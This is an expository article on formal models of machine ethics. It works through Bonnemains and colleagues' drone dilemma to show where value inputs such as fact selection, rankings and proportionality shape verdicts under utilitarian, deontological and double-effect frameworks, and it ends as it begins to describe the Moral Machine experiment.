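# Subjective choices in formal models of machine ethics: facts, preferences and references

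## What a formal ethics model is, and what "subjective" means here

Machine ethics is the attempt to make artificial agents (programs or robots that choose among possible actions) take moral considerations into account. It draws on computer science and moral philosophy. In typical cases, the machine cannot avoid a choice that matters morally. For example, a rescue robot has to pick which earthquake victims to help first, and a home-care robot has to weigh its user's privacy against the user's need for nursing. *Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) gives both examples and distinguishes this technical project from ethical reflection on how people research and use autonomous machines.

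Many machines have moral effects but contain no representation of moral principles. A cash machine, for example, must give customers the right sum, and it does so because its programmers wrote code for that, without representing honesty in it. The philosopher James Moor, who used this example in 2006, called such machines implicit ethical agents. An explicit ethical agent contains moral principles in a form it can reason with, much as a chess program contains a representation of the board and the legal moves. Human beings are full ethical agents on Moor's scale, because they also have consciousness and free will. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), reports that research in the field aims mainly at explicit ethical agents.

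One way to build an explicit ethical agent is to write a formal ethics model, which is a set of definitions and rules that a program uses to compute a moral verdict on a decision. Bonnemains and colleagues start from the smallest set of concepts that moral reasoning seems to need and define a language over them. Their program then judges each decision acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined. This approach requires explicit definitions. People can call a harm "proportionate" without saying what it is proportionate to or how the two are compared, but a program needs both to run. The same inputs always give the same verdict, and the steps of the computation can serve as an explanation because they show which condition a decision met or failed.

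Existing systems do only part of this. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues surveyed 48 ethical machines and found that nearly 35% explained their output and only 27% processed their input automatically. For the rest, a person had to do at least some of the work of putting the situation into a form the program could read, and the choices made in doing so can affect the result.

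### Inputs and inferences

A toy model of a delivery robot heading towards a pedestrian needs only three lines.

1. If the robot swerves, the parcel breaks and the pedestrian is unhurt; if it carries straight on, the parcel stays whole and the pedestrian breaks a leg.
2. A broken parcel and an unhurt pedestrian are better than a whole parcel and a hurt pedestrian.
3. A decision is acceptable if its outcome is better than that of every alternative, and unacceptable if some alternative has a better outcome.

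A program computes from these lines that swerving is acceptable and carrying straight on is not. Line 1 lists facts, which here are variables that each describe one item in the situation and take opposed values, such as whole and broken. Line 2 is a value input, something the model needs that observation alone does not settle. Line 3 is the rule that leads from the inputs to a verdict, which Bonnemains and colleagues call a judgement function. The inference is the step that applies line 3 to lines 1 and 2.

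If we reverse line 2 so that the intact parcel ranks first, running into the pedestrian becomes acceptable. The program has made no error of reasoning, so a logician would have to accept both versions as valid.

This limits what formal proof can do for an ethics model. Some researchers verify their systems with a model checker, a tool that tests whether a stated property holds in every possible execution of a program. Zhong and colleagues describe a robot that is supposed to keep people from falling into a hole. Its verifiers proved, among other properties, that the robot selects an action it predicts will end in a fall only if it predicts that every other action would too. Such a proof is useful because it establishes that the program meets its specification, but as Tolmeijer and colleagues point out, the method presupposes that a correct and widely accepted specification already exists.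 Checking that the program obeys line 2 of the toy model, for example, does not prove line 2 itself.

Line 3 also takes a moral position, because it judges decisions only by their outcomes, a standard many people reject. Neither line 2 nor line 3 follows from facts alone (philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought").

### Three ethical theories

The judgement function usually comes from an ethical theory. A formalised theory that produces verdicts is called a framework, and three frameworks recur throughout this literature.

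Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the family of theories on which only consequences matter. It holds that the right decision is the one that produces the greatest overall well-being, counting everyone affected. A utilitarian program therefore has to compare outcomes, either by ranking them or by giving each a number. Zhong and colleagues report that many implementations add up the numbers, and that some leave open how to obtain them.

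In deontology, a decision is right if it follows the applicable duties or rules, even when breaking them would lead to a better result. The program needs a list of duties, or a classification of decisions as good, neutral or bad. It also needs a way to resolve conflicts between duties.

The doctrine of double effect applies to acts that have both good and harmful effects. It permits the harm if the act is not wrong in itself, if the harm is a side effect rather than the goal or the means to the good effect, and if the harm is proportionate to the good. This is the most demanding framework to program because it requires classifying acts, specifying what causes what, and comparing harms with benefits.

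The three frameworks can give different verdicts on the same case. In a well-known thought experiment, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. In Bonnemains and colleagues' model, pushing him is acceptable under the utilitarian framework, because they rank five people alive above one. The deontological framework gives the opposite verdict, because they classify pushing as bad and doing nothing as neutral. Under double effect, both options are unacceptable, because pushing is a bad act that uses the man's death as a means, and doing nothing allows five deaths that are out of proportion to the one life it spares. They add that these formal versions are their own interpretations, since there is no consensus on how to interpret an ethical theory for this purpose. A modeller who chooses double effect must therefore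 still decide most of the details of its formal specification.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

The theories concern what a verdict is based on. How the moral content gets into the machine is a separate question, for which the field still uses a classification that Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach proposed in 2005.

In top-down design, people write a theory or a set of rules into the program. ETHAN, a system for cases in which civil air navigation rules conflict, has four ranked principles: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, do not damage property. It looks for the course of action that violates them least. In bottom-up design, the system learns from examples. Delphi, a language model from 2021, learned from a large collection of people's judgements about everyday situations. Hybrid designs combine the two. MedEthEx, an adviser for healthcare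 workers, starts with duties taken from a standard work on biomedical ethics. An ethicist then gives the right answer for each training case and estimates how strongly each option satisfies or violates each duty. The program generalises from these cases to a rule about which duty prevails when.

A model that learns still has value inputs, but they enter at a different point. ETHAN's are in the ranking of the four principles, while Delphi's are in the judgements it was trained on and the choice of which judgements to collect. MedEthEx has some of each, and the ethicist's estimates explain why it favours one duty over another.

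Most work has been top-down. Tolmeijer and colleagues found in 2020 that most systems were top-down, a little under a quarter were hybrids, and only about 10% relied on learning techniques alone. The table of decision methods in Zhong and colleagues, published in March 2025, has 32 top-down entries, 12 bottom-up and 8 hybrid. These two sets of figures don't establish a trend, because the earlier survey aimed to be exhaustive within strict criteria, the later one aimed to be representative, and they classify some of the same systems differently. Truth-Teller and SIROCCO, two programs that compare a new moral problem with stored cases, are top-down in the 2020 survey and bottom-up in the 2025 one. A neural network that Marcello Guarini trained in 2006 to classify cases of killing and letting die changes from hybrid to bottom-up. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of classification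 involves some subjectivity.

They described attention and support as moving towards data-driven methods, helped by a growing number of benchmark datasets of moral judgements for language models. Logic-based systems remained easier to inspect but hard to use outside well-defined settings, since people have to encode all the relevant information by hand. Nearly half of the top-down papers they examined contained no evaluation at all. They also doubted that data alone is an appropriate guide in ethically sensitive contexts. An early review had listed the difficulty of computing moral verdicts without simplifying assumptions or "subjective interpretation" as an open problem, and it was still open nearly two decades later. The more capable language models of 2026 have the same difficulty, because someone still has to decide whose judgements they learn from.

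### Three senses of "subjective"

The meaning of "subjective" shifts in this literature. In their closing discussion, Bonnemains and colleagues call their ranking of facts subjective, call the interpretation of sensor data "designer dependent", and suggest that whether something counts as positive or negative is likely to depend on what society thinks of it. These look like three different complaints, and answering one may not answer the others.

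A moral claim can be subjective in the sense that its truth depends on someone's attitudes, which makes it mind-dependent. If cruelty is wrong only because people disapprove of it, its wrongness is mind-dependent. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Anti-realists deny this. Some think moral truths depend on attitudes, some think there are no moral truths, and others think moral sentences express attitudes rather than describe anything. The dispute is old, and Tolmeijer and colleagues note that the existence of objective moral values remains controversial.

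A choice can be subjective in that it is discretionary, meaning that informed and careful modellers could make it differently on the same evidence. Such a choice need not involve morality. For example, two engineers calibrating a sensor may set its threshold at slightly different points, each for good reasons.

A standard can also be relative to a person or group. A model's reference is the person, group, text or dataset whose judgements it uses as its standard. SIROCCO's reference is the ethics code of an American engineers' society, so its output concerns how that code applies to a case. A different reference could give a different output. Whether the code contains a given clause is still neither mind-dependent nor discretionary, since anyone can look it up.

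It seems that a choice can be discretionary even if morality is mind-independent, as realists believe, though people often assume otherwise. Suppose that realism is true, and that two programmers who both accept it are writing the model for a rescue robot. The robot can reach only one of two rooms before a building collapses. Room A holds two people who can each expect to live five more years, and room B holds one person who can expect to live forty. One programmer measures outcomes by lives saved and chooses room A, where the robot would save two lives rather than one. The other measures them by years of life saved and chooses room B, where it would save forty years rather than ten. They agree about the building and about everyone's health. They also agree that there is a correct answer, so at least one of them is mistaken, but they can't work out which from realism alone.

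Asking other people would not help modellers much. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that even those who believe in objective values accept that working out what is morally permissible is a harder kind of problem than recognising a giraffe in a picture, and that experts in normative ethics are sometimes deeply divided on fundamental issues. Bonnemains and colleagues deal with one part of the problem by assuming that all human lives are exactly equal in value. They call this a strong assumption, made to avoid further questions about comparing the value of lives. The assumption may well be true, but it is in the model because they chose to include it.

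A realist might reply that this is merely ignorance, and that further moral inquiry could remove it. That may be true, but the programmers still need a measure before the robot goes into the building, and given current knowledge, a careful person could defend either measure.

An input can also depend on someone's attitudes without being discretionary. Which drink a patient likes best depends entirely on the patient's attitudes, yet a care robot instructed to bring that drink has no discretion about what to bring. Anti-realism would not make every value input discretionary either. Hardly any informed and careful person would rank the parcel in the toy model above the pedestrian's leg, whatever their views on the nature of moral truth. Tolmeijer and colleagues similarly warn against making too much of moral disagreement, because in many ordinary settings dilemmas are rare and laypeople and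 experts largely agree on what decent behaviour is.

Someone who calls a modelling choice subjective, or discretionary, has to produce an alternative that a careful modeller could defend. Whether that alternative changes any verdict is a separate question. The main question about formal ethics models is how many discretionary choices a model contains and how much its verdicts depend on them, which realists and anti-realists can investigate together.

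## A complete model at work: the drone dilemma

The model by Bonnemains and colleagues is small enough to set out in full. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier presented a first version in 2016, in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, and applied it to two trolley problems. In 2018 they changed several definitions and added a thought experiment of their own, the drone dilemma, which they worked through from the description of the situation to the verdicts.

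A military drone is assigned to destroy an automated missile launcher. According to intelligence reports, the launcher's target is a munitions factory of great strategic value to the drone's side. Before the drone can attack, a missile heads for a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone. The launcher then survives and is likely to target the factory. The drone can instead destroy the launcher. The factory is then safe, but the missile destroys the shed and harms the civilians.

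### Facts, decisions and events

A fact can describe an object, a person or a group, and it has two values, one of which must be the negation of the other. A world state is a list of facts with their values. The drone dilemma has four facts, and a small circle marks the opposite value of each.

| Item | Value | Opposite value |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | h: safe | h°: harmed |
| Drone | d: undamaged | d°: destroyed |
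| Goal (destroying the launcher) | o: reached | o°: not reached |
| Factory | s: undamaged | s°: threatened |

The initial state is [h, d, o°, s]. The humans are safe, the drone and the factory are undamaged, and the drone has not yet reached its goal.

Bonnemains and colleagues' rule is to include only facts whose values change as a result of the agent's decision. The list omits the supply shed, although its fate also depends on what the drone does. The two values for the factory do not quite fit the definition either, since a threatened factory can still be undamaged. Bonnemains and colleagues note that a drone that blocks the missile can never reach its goal afterwards, so a third value, "compromised", would be more accurate than "not reached". They think the rest of the model could handle facts with three or more values.

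A decision is a choice to do something, or to do nothing and let the world evolve. An event is something that happens and changes facts. Many other models are based on actions, but Bonnemains and colleagues separate decisions from events because the world also changes without the agent. For example, when the drone pursues its goal, the civilians are harmed by a missile that somebody else launched, which is hard to represent in a model containing only the agent's actions.

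Two functions connect these concepts. Event takes a decision and returns the resulting event. Consequence takes an event and a world state and returns a new world state in which the same facts may have different values.

- If the drone blocks the missile, the event is that the missile destroys the drone, and the consequence is [h, d°, o°, s°].
- If the drone pursues its goal, the event is that it destroys the launcher, and the consequence is [h°, d, o, s].

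Every fact therefore has opposite values in the two outcomes. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that the agent knows all its possible decisions and all their effects, and that it has already recognised the situation as a dilemma. They concede that real effects are often uncertain or unexpected. In their general assumptions, they also count doing nothing as a possible decision, but they give the drone only the two options above.

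### Labels, preferences and fields

So far the model only describes. Moral content enters with the functions Positive and Negative, which take a world state and return the facts in it that count as good or bad. A fact can't be both. The definition allows a fact to be neither, though in the drone dilemma every fact gets a label:

- Blocking the missile: Positive = {h}, Negative = {d°, o°, s°}
- Pursuing the goal: Positive = {d, o, s}, Negative = {h°}

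Formally, a fact is positive if it benefits the agent and negative if it is undesirable for the agent. A drone does not seem able to benefit from anything, so in practice the labels reflect what its designers consider good or bad.

The next element is the preference relation, written f > g when fact f is preferred to fact g. It is a strict order, so no fact is preferred to itself, two facts cannot each be preferred to the other, and if f > g and g > k, then f > k. It is also partial, so some pairs of facts may be unranked. In the 2016 version, which uses the term consequentialism rather than utilitarianism, Bonnemains and colleagues ranked whole sets of facts directly, with no preference relation between single facts. They also warned that preferences depend on context. For example, someone who would accept a painful foot to break the fall of a crystal glass might not accept a cut finger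 to get back a ring.

In the trolley problems, facts can be ranked by counting lives, assuming that all lives are equal. The facts of the drone dilemma can't be ranked this way, because the number of civilians and the value of the factory aren't given. Even with those figures, Bonnemains and colleagues would reject a purely numerical comparison, because they consider lives and strategic goods hardly comparable. Bonnemains and Tessier also contributed to *Éthique et agents autonomes* (2018), a white paper from the French research project ETHICAA. It accepts numbers for countable things, such as victims or financial gains, but also warns that reducing incomparable facts to figures can produce dangerous comparisons.

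The 2018 model deals with this by grouping facts into classes called fields. The modeller ranks whole fields instead of single facts. If field A ranks above field B, any positive fact in A is preferred to any positive fact in B. For negative facts the order is reversed, because a loss in the lower field is the lesser evil. Bonnemains and colleagues compare this to a lexicographic preference, which works like alphabetical order, where later letters matter only when the earlier ones are the same.

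They put h and h° in a field for humans and everything else in a field for goods, including the drone's military goal. Then they rank humans above goods. From this ranking the program can derive six preferences:

- h > d, h > o and h > s
- d° > h°, o° > h° and s° > h°

The last of these means that a threatened factory is better than harmed humans. Bonnemains and colleagues admit that a ranking of fields can lead to questionable conclusions, because it ignores the size of each harm. A slight injury to one person would outweigh the loss of any number of factories.

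The preferences above relate single facts, but an outcome is a set of facts, so comparing outcomes requires an aggregation criterion. Bonnemains and colleagues offer two. Suppose F and G are sets of facts and R is a relation between single facts, such as preference.

- EachForOne: F stands in the relation to G if every fact in F has R to at least one fact in G.
- OneForEach: F stands in the relation to G if, for every fact in G, at least one fact in F has R to it.

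They write ≻ for the resulting preference between sets. It need not be a strict order, even though the preference between single facts is one.

### The utilitarian verdict

The verdict is "acceptable" if the decision violates none of the framework's principles, "unacceptable" if it violates at least one, and "undetermined" if there is no way to tell.

Under the utilitarian framework, one decision is better than another if its set of positive facts is preferred to the other's, which Bonnemains and colleagues call the "better good", and its set of negative facts is also preferred, which they call the "lesser evil". The better decision is acceptable and the other is unacceptable. If neither is better, both are undetermined. When there are more than two options, a decision is acceptable only if it is better than all the others, and unacceptable if any other is better.

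Without the ranking of fields, the program contains no preference between humans and goods, and both of the drone's decisions are undetermined. The calculation below includes the ranking.

1. The positive facts to compare are {h} and {d, o, s}. Since h is preferred to each of d, o and s, {h} ≻ {d, o, s}.
2. The negative facts to compare are {d°, o°, s°} and {h°}. Since each of d°, o° and s° is preferred to h°, {d°, o°, s°} ≻ {h°}.
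3. Blocking the missile meets both conditions, so it is acceptable, and pursuing the goal is unacceptable.

Both aggregation criteria give this result. It depends heavily on the single line that ranks humans above goods, and that line applies equally whether the missile would injure one person or kill hundreds.

### The deontological verdict

The deontological framework uses a function called DecisionNature, which returns good, neutral or bad for each decision, with good ranked above neutral and neutral above bad. A decision is acceptable if its nature is at least neutral and unacceptable if it is bad.

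Bonnemains and colleagues assume, without argument, that both of the drone's decisions are good "in this context", so both are acceptable. The framework cannot help the drone choose between them because it cannot rank acceptable decisions.

In the 2016 version, DecisionNature could also return "undetermined" when information was lacking, which made the verdict undetermined too. The 2018 version has no such value, so its deontological framework always produces a definite verdict, even if the modeller had no firm basis for classifying the decision.

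### The double effect verdict

The model turns the conditions of double effect into three tests, and a decision is acceptable if it passes them all.

1. Its nature is good or neutral.
2. No negative fact in its outcome is a means to a positive one.
3. The set of negative facts is proportional to the set of positive facts.

The model does not test whether harm is the agent's goal, because it does not represent intentions. Bonnemains and colleagues assume instead that the agent never wishes for negative facts.

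For the second test they introduce a causal operator, p ⊢ Fq, meaning that p brings about q at some point in every possible future. The F comes from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and means "eventually". The two trolley cases of the 2016 version illustrate the operator. Pushing the heavy man fails the test because his death brings about the survival of the five workers. In the other case, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it kills one person. The five then survive because the trolley changed track, not because that person died. Moving the switch passes all three tests.

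The third test needs the proportionality relation. Bonnemains and colleagues write f ⊏ g when f is less important than g or about as important, and ⊑ for the corresponding relation between sets. Every fact is proportional to itself. The relation can hold in one direction without holding in the other. For example, it is proportionate to hit someone who is trying to kill you, but not to try to kill someone who has hit you. Bonnemains and colleagues say importance depends on the context and the agent. Their 2016 example is a price that one buyer finds fair and another finds too high.

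They also assume that proportionality is transitive, so that if f ⊏ g and g ⊏ k, then f ⊏ k. But "about as important" need not be transitive. Suppose importance could be scored, and two facts counted as about equally important when their scores differed by at most 5 points. A harm of 110 would be proportional to a benefit of 105, and 105 to 100, so by transitivity 110 would be proportional to 100, although they are 10 points apart. A long enough chain would make a huge harm proportional to a trivial benefit. The drone dilemma has too few comparisons for this to happen, but it could happen in a larger model.

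The two aggregation criteria can give different results for proportionality. The 2016 version calls them "democratic" (EachForOne) and "elitist" (OneForEach). In it, Bonnemains and colleagues give the example of Sam, who steals a sweet, feels guilty and gets punished. Sam thinks the guilt is proportional to having the sweet, but the punishment is not. EachForOne requires every negative fact to be proportional to some positive fact, so the theft fails this test because of the punishment. OneForEach only requires each positive fact to have some negative fact proportional to it, so the theft passes because of the guilt.

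Bonnemains and colleagues make four assumptions about proportionality for the drone: d° ⊏ h, o° ⊏ h, s° ⊏ h and h° ⊏ s. Under the first three, losing the drone, missing the goal and leaving the factory under threat are each proportional to the safety of the humans. Under the fourth, harm to the humans is proportional to an undamaged factory.

Blocking the missile passes the first test because it is classified as good. It fails the second because the drone's destruction keeps the humans safe (d° ⊢ Fh), which makes a negative fact a means to a positive one. Blocking passes the proportionality test under both criteria, but it is still judged unacceptable.

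Pursuing the goal is also good by assumption, and it passes the second test because harming the humans does nothing to preserve the drone, reach the goal or protect the factory. The third test is whether {h°} ⊑ {d, o, s}. EachForOne requires h° to be proportional to at least one of the three positive facts, and h° ⊏ s satisfies this. OneForEach requires h° to be proportional to all three, but Bonnemains and colleagues hold that harm to humans is not proportional to an undamaged drone. The calculation depends on this judgement, although it is not among their four listed assumptions. Pursuing the goal is therefore acceptable under EachForOne and unacceptable under OneForEach.

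There is some tension between h° ⊏ s and the ranking of humans above goods. Someone can hold both views, since a harm can be the greater evil and still be close enough in importance to count as proportionate. But the model has no rule connecting preference with proportionality, so a modeller could enter incompatible views of what human safety is worth without the program reporting an error.

### The verdicts compared

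Bonnemains and colleagues obtain the following verdicts for the drone.

| Decision | Utilitarian framework, with ranked fields | Deontological framework | Doctrine of double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the missile | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Pursue the goal | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable under EachForOne, unacceptable under OneForEach |

Neither decision is acceptable under all three frameworks. The double effect verdict on blocking is perhaps the strangest, because the harm that serves as a means is only the loss of a machine. Bonnemains and colleagues also question this verdict, noting that their version of the doctrine forbids self-sacrifice and asking whether a machine should be expected to sacrifice itself when a human life is at risk. They conclude that one framework is not enough for an ethical decision, but their model has no procedure for settling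 disagreements between frameworks.

In 2016 they had compared how often the frameworks agreed across the two trolley problems and an early drone case that they did not describe. The consequentialist and deontological verdicts differed most. Double effect was close to both, which they attributed to its mixture of rules about decisions and consequences. Three dilemmas are too few to show how the frameworks compare in general, especially as the same people chose the dilemmas and the inputs.

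### Where the subjectivity lies

Bonnemains and colleagues end the 2018 paper by looking for where a designer's views affect the result. They begin with the facts. People select and calibrate the sensors, collect data for a purpose that narrows what they notice, and can never list every fact about a situation. On the utilitarian side, they ask which consequences count and for whom. They choose to stop at the state that directly follows the event and consider only the agent and the people and goods involved in the dilemma.

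They find the nature of a decision hard to assess, because people would probably judge reporting a criminal differently from reporting someone in 1945. They think proportionality depends on common sense and personal convictions, and they call the judgement that the loss of a drone is proportional to human safety "a military concern". They add that other aggregation criteria, or combinations of them, are possible. ETHICAA raises similar questions about modelling in general, including what entitles anyone to call a consequence "positive" or an action "good".

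The drone verdicts required at least these value inputs:

1. The choice of four facts, their possible values and two available decisions.
2. The labels, which make h, d, o and s positive and their opposites negative.
3. The assignment of facts to fields, with the military goal and the factory both among the goods.
4. The ranking of humans above goods.
5. The utilitarian rule that a better decision must bring both the greater good and the lesser evil.
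6. The classification of both decisions as good.
7. The deontological rule that any decision of at least neutral nature is acceptable.
8. The causal judgements that the drone's destruction is a means of saving the humans, and that harm to the humans is not a means to anything good.
9. The four proportionality assumptions, and the further judgement that harm to humans is not proportional to an undamaged drone.
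10. The aggregation criterion.

The equality of human lives is not on the list, because the calculation never uses the number of civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues discuss most of the items on it as sources of subjectivity, but not the assignment of facts to fields or the causal judgements.

They claim that formalising ethical concepts makes it possible to identify subjectivity and locate it more precisely, not that it removes subjectivity. The drone dilemma largely supports this. Someone who objects to the verdict that the drone may let the missile hit can trace the verdict to h° ⊏ s and EachForOne, and then argue about those two inputs. An objection to something the modeller left out, such as the supply shed, is harder to trace because no line in the model refers to the shed.

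## Choosing which facts describe the situation

The drone model leaves out more than the supply shed. Before any moral rule can apply, someone has to decide what the sensors record, which people and goods to include, how finely to divide them into facts, how far ahead to follow the consequences, and which options the machine has. Each of these decisions can change a verdict, though they can look purely technical.

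Suppose the drone's camera software gives a 60% probability that some warm shapes near the shed are people. If its designers set the detection threshold at 50%, the safety of those people becomes a fact in the model. If they set it at 70%, it doesn't, and the model contains no reason to block the missile. Either threshold could be reasonable, since a lower one misses fewer people but produces more false alarms.

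The time horizon affects which people are in the model. Bonnemains and colleagues stop at the state directly after the event, when the factory is under threat but still standing. One step later, the launcher may fire at the factory and kill the people who work there. If a modeller adds the fact w, "workers safe", to the field of humans, blocking the missile leads to w° and pursuing the goal leads to w. Each decision then harms some humans, and the model defines no preference between the two groups. Bonnemains and colleagues did not work through this variant, but under their definitions the utilitarian verdict on both decisions becomes undetermined, whichever aggregation criterion the program uses.

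Modellers can also divide the same situation into more or fewer facts. Under the OneForEach criterion, double effect rules out pursuing the goal because the harm to humans is not proportional to an undamaged drone. But a modeller could merge the drone, the goal and the factory into a single fact, "mission accomplished". Anyone who accepts that the harm is proportional to an undamaged factory would presumably accept that it is proportional to a success that includes the factory. Pursuing the goal would then pass the proportionality test under both criteria, even though the situation has not changed.

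The list of options matters too. Suppose the drone could also do nothing. The missile would then harm the civilians, the launcher would survive and the factory would remain under threat. The only benefit would be an undamaged drone. This seems clearly worse than blocking the missile, so adding it should make no difference to the utilitarian verdict on blocking. The verdict stays the same under EachForOne, but under OneForEach it changes from acceptable to undetermined. To count as the lesser evil under OneForEach, blocking must have, for every negative fact that doing nothing leads to, some negative fact that is preferable to it. Doing nothing leaves the goal unreached and the factory threatened. No negative fact of blocking is preferable to either of these, because the model doesn't rank losses of goods against each other.

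### The rule of listing only what changes

Bonnemains and colleagues list only the facts that the agent's decision changes. This rule excludes many irrelevant details, such as the colour of the shed, and keeps the calculation short, but it does not settle which facts belong in the model.

It is unclear whether a modeller must list every fact that changes. If not, the rule permits the four facts in the published model, but it also permits any two of them. If every changing fact must be listed, the model must include the shed, the missile, the drone's fuel, the smoke and the temperature of the surrounding air. Most of these have no moral importance, so a fact can change without being morally relevant. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue that any sensible description of a morally sensitive choice has to separate the morally relevant features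 from the rest. In their example, a person is deciding whether to give money to Doctors Without Borders. It is relevant that people are dying and need a doctor, but not that the doctors are 179 cm tall on average and have brown eyes.

Some relevant facts also stay the same whatever the agent does. The drone's decision cannot change who launched the missile, whether the civilians had received a warning, or whether the drone's commanders had promised to protect them, and many people would consider at least one of these facts important. The same is true of the year in Bonnemains and colleagues' own example of reporting someone in 1945, so the rule keeps it off the list. The year can still influence the verdict if a person takes it into account when classifying the decision as good, neutral or bad, but the program does not receive it as input.

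Finally, what changes depends on the options and the time horizon. The workers in the factory are unharmed directly after the event, but they may all be dead an hour later. A modeller therefore has to choose the options and the time horizon before applying the rule.

### The drone dilemma with two facts

A modeller could defend a shorter list of facts than the published one. The drone can be dropped because it is a replaceable machine. So can the goal of destroying the launcher, which matters mainly because it protects the factory, so listing both arguably counts one good twice. That leaves the humans (h) and the factory (s). The following calculation uses the definitions from Bonnemains and colleagues' paper and keeps all their assumptions about these two facts, but it does not appear in the paper.

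1. The initial state is [h, s]. Blocking the missile leads to [h, s°], and pursuing the goal leads to [h°, s].
2. Blocking therefore has one positive fact, h, and one negative fact, s°. Pursuing the goal has one positive fact, s, and one negative fact, h°.
3. Both decisions pass the test of their nature, because Bonnemains and colleagues classify both as good.
4. Both pass the test that no harm is a means to a good. A threatened factory does nothing to keep the humans safe, and harm to the humans does nothing to protect the factory.
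5. Blocking passes the proportionality test if {s°} ⊑ {h}. With a single fact on each side, EachForOne and OneForEach both reduce to s° ⊏ h, which is one of the published assumptions.
6. Pursuing the goal passes if {h°} ⊑ {s}. Both criteria reduce to h° ⊏ s, which is also a published assumption.

Both decisions are therefore acceptable under double effect with either criterion. In the published version, blocking was unacceptable, and pursuing the goal was acceptable only under EachForOne. The utilitarian and deontological verdicts stay the same, so blocking the missile is now acceptable under all three frameworks, whereas previously no decision was.

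The verdict on blocking changed at step 4. With four facts, blocking fails that test because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the humans. In the shorter version, the drone would still be destroyed, but its destruction is no longer listed as a fact, so the program cannot detect a harmful means. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether double effect should forbid the loss of a machine as a means. The choice of facts therefore depends on a moral judgement about machines, even though it looks like a judgement about relevance.

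### Sen's informational basis

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen studied this dependence more generally. In *On Weights and Measures*, Sen (1977) showed that principles for evaluating social welfare work partly by making some types of information "inadmissible". Two situations that differ only in inadmissible information must receive the same judgement. In *Information and invariance in normative choice*, Sen (2011) applies the idea to any principle of choice. We can understand and assess a principle by the information it demands and the information it "rules out", which he calls its informational basis.

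Classical utilitarianism, for instance, uses facts about each person's well-being only to calculate the total. Suppose one policy gives two people 10 units each, while another gives one of them 19 and the other 1. Both totals are 20, so a utilitarian has to judge the policies equally good. A utilitarian can't take into account how the well-being is distributed or how people came to have what they have. In a historical theory of entitlements, such as Robert Nozick's, the justice of a distribution depends on how people acquired their holdings.

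Sen's approach provides a practical test for a formal ethics model, which is to change one feature of a situation, keep everything else the same, and see whether the verdict could ever change. The published drone model does not distinguish between one civilian and a thousand, or between a missile the enemy launched and one the drone's own side launched by mistake, so its verdicts cannot depend on these differences.

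Choosing a moral theory removes some of the discretion in selecting facts. A programmer who has adopted classical utilitarianism needs facts about well-being and can leave out who launched the missile, except where it affects well-being. Choosing a theory helps less when a single list of facts has to serve several frameworks, as in the drone model, because a list short enough for one framework may omit facts that another requires. For double effect, for example, the list must include every harm that could serve as a means, while a utilitarian can ignore whether a harm is a means or a side effect.

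### Relevant properties and how they weigh

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, offer a precise way to describe these differences. They represent a moral theory by a reasons structure, which consists of which properties of the options matter in each situation and which sets of those properties outweigh which others.

- A context K is a situation in which an agent has to choose, and [K] is the set of options available in it.
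- A property is a feature that an option has in a context. Some properties depend only on the option. A vegetarian meal, for instance, is vegetarian on any menu. Others depend on the context too, such as being the most calorific meal on the menu.
- The normative relevance function N gives the set N(K) of properties that matter in context K. N(x, K) is the set of those properties that option x has.
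- The weighing relation ⊵ compares sets of properties. S ⊵ T means that S outweighs T or ties with it.

An option is permissible if its set of relevant properties outweighs or ties with the set for every available option:

R(K) = {x ∈ [K] : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y ∈ [K]}

Suppose a planner can give two people 12 and 3 units of welfare (option A) or 5 units each (option B), and each person is entitled to 5. For a utilitarian, only total welfare is relevant. A has the property "total welfare is 15", which outweighs B's property "total welfare is 10", so only A is permissible. For someone who wants to satisfy as many people's entitlements as possible, the relevant properties are "the first person's entitlement is satisfied" and "the second person's entitlement is satisfied". A has only the first property and B has both, so only B is permissible. They can agree about every number in the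 example and still reach opposite verdicts, because they treat different properties as relevant.

The entitlements are also a problem for the rule of listing only what changes. Each person is entitled to 5 whatever the planner does, so the rule would leave the entitlement off the list. Whether the entitlement is satisfied does change, but working that out requires knowing the entitlement.

Dietrich and List use an example of Sen's to show why the available options can matter. A polite guest doesn't take the biggest piece of cake. If there is a big, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium one or the small one. If the big piece is gone, only the small one is permissible, because the medium piece is now the biggest. No fixed ranking of the pieces can produce both verdicts, since the first requires the medium and small pieces to be tied and the second requires the small piece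 to rank higher. A reasons structure can produce both with a single relevant property, "biggest piece on offer", and a weighing relation that ranks lacking this property above having it.

Another solution would be to describe the options more finely, so that taking the medium piece when a bigger one is available is a different option from taking it when no bigger one is. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that realistic models of preference need such descriptions, because people care whether taking a biscuit is polite, and that depends on more than the biscuit's intrinsic properties. Dietrich and List warn that if the description of each option includes its whole context, no option ever occurs twice, and a ranking can reproduce any set of verdicts without explaining them.

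Their own method has a similar limit, which they acknowledge. If every logically possible property is admissible, a reasons structure can represent any pattern of verdicts, for instance by treating "being option x in context K" as relevant. They suggest excluding such far-fetched properties. The formalism specifies exactly which properties a modeller has chosen to treat as relevant, but the modeller needs some other basis for choosing them.

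Dietrich and List show that the relevant properties are hard to infer from verdicts people already accept, because two theories can agree about which options are permissible in every context and still give different reasons. One person might approve of blocking the missile because it saves lives, and another because soldiers have a duty to shield civilians. If their verdicts always coincided, nobody could tell from the verdicts alone which of them had the right properties in mind.

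### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to find out which facts people treat as relevant is the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars that researchers opened to the public in June 2016 and offered in ten languages. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries, dependencies and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*.

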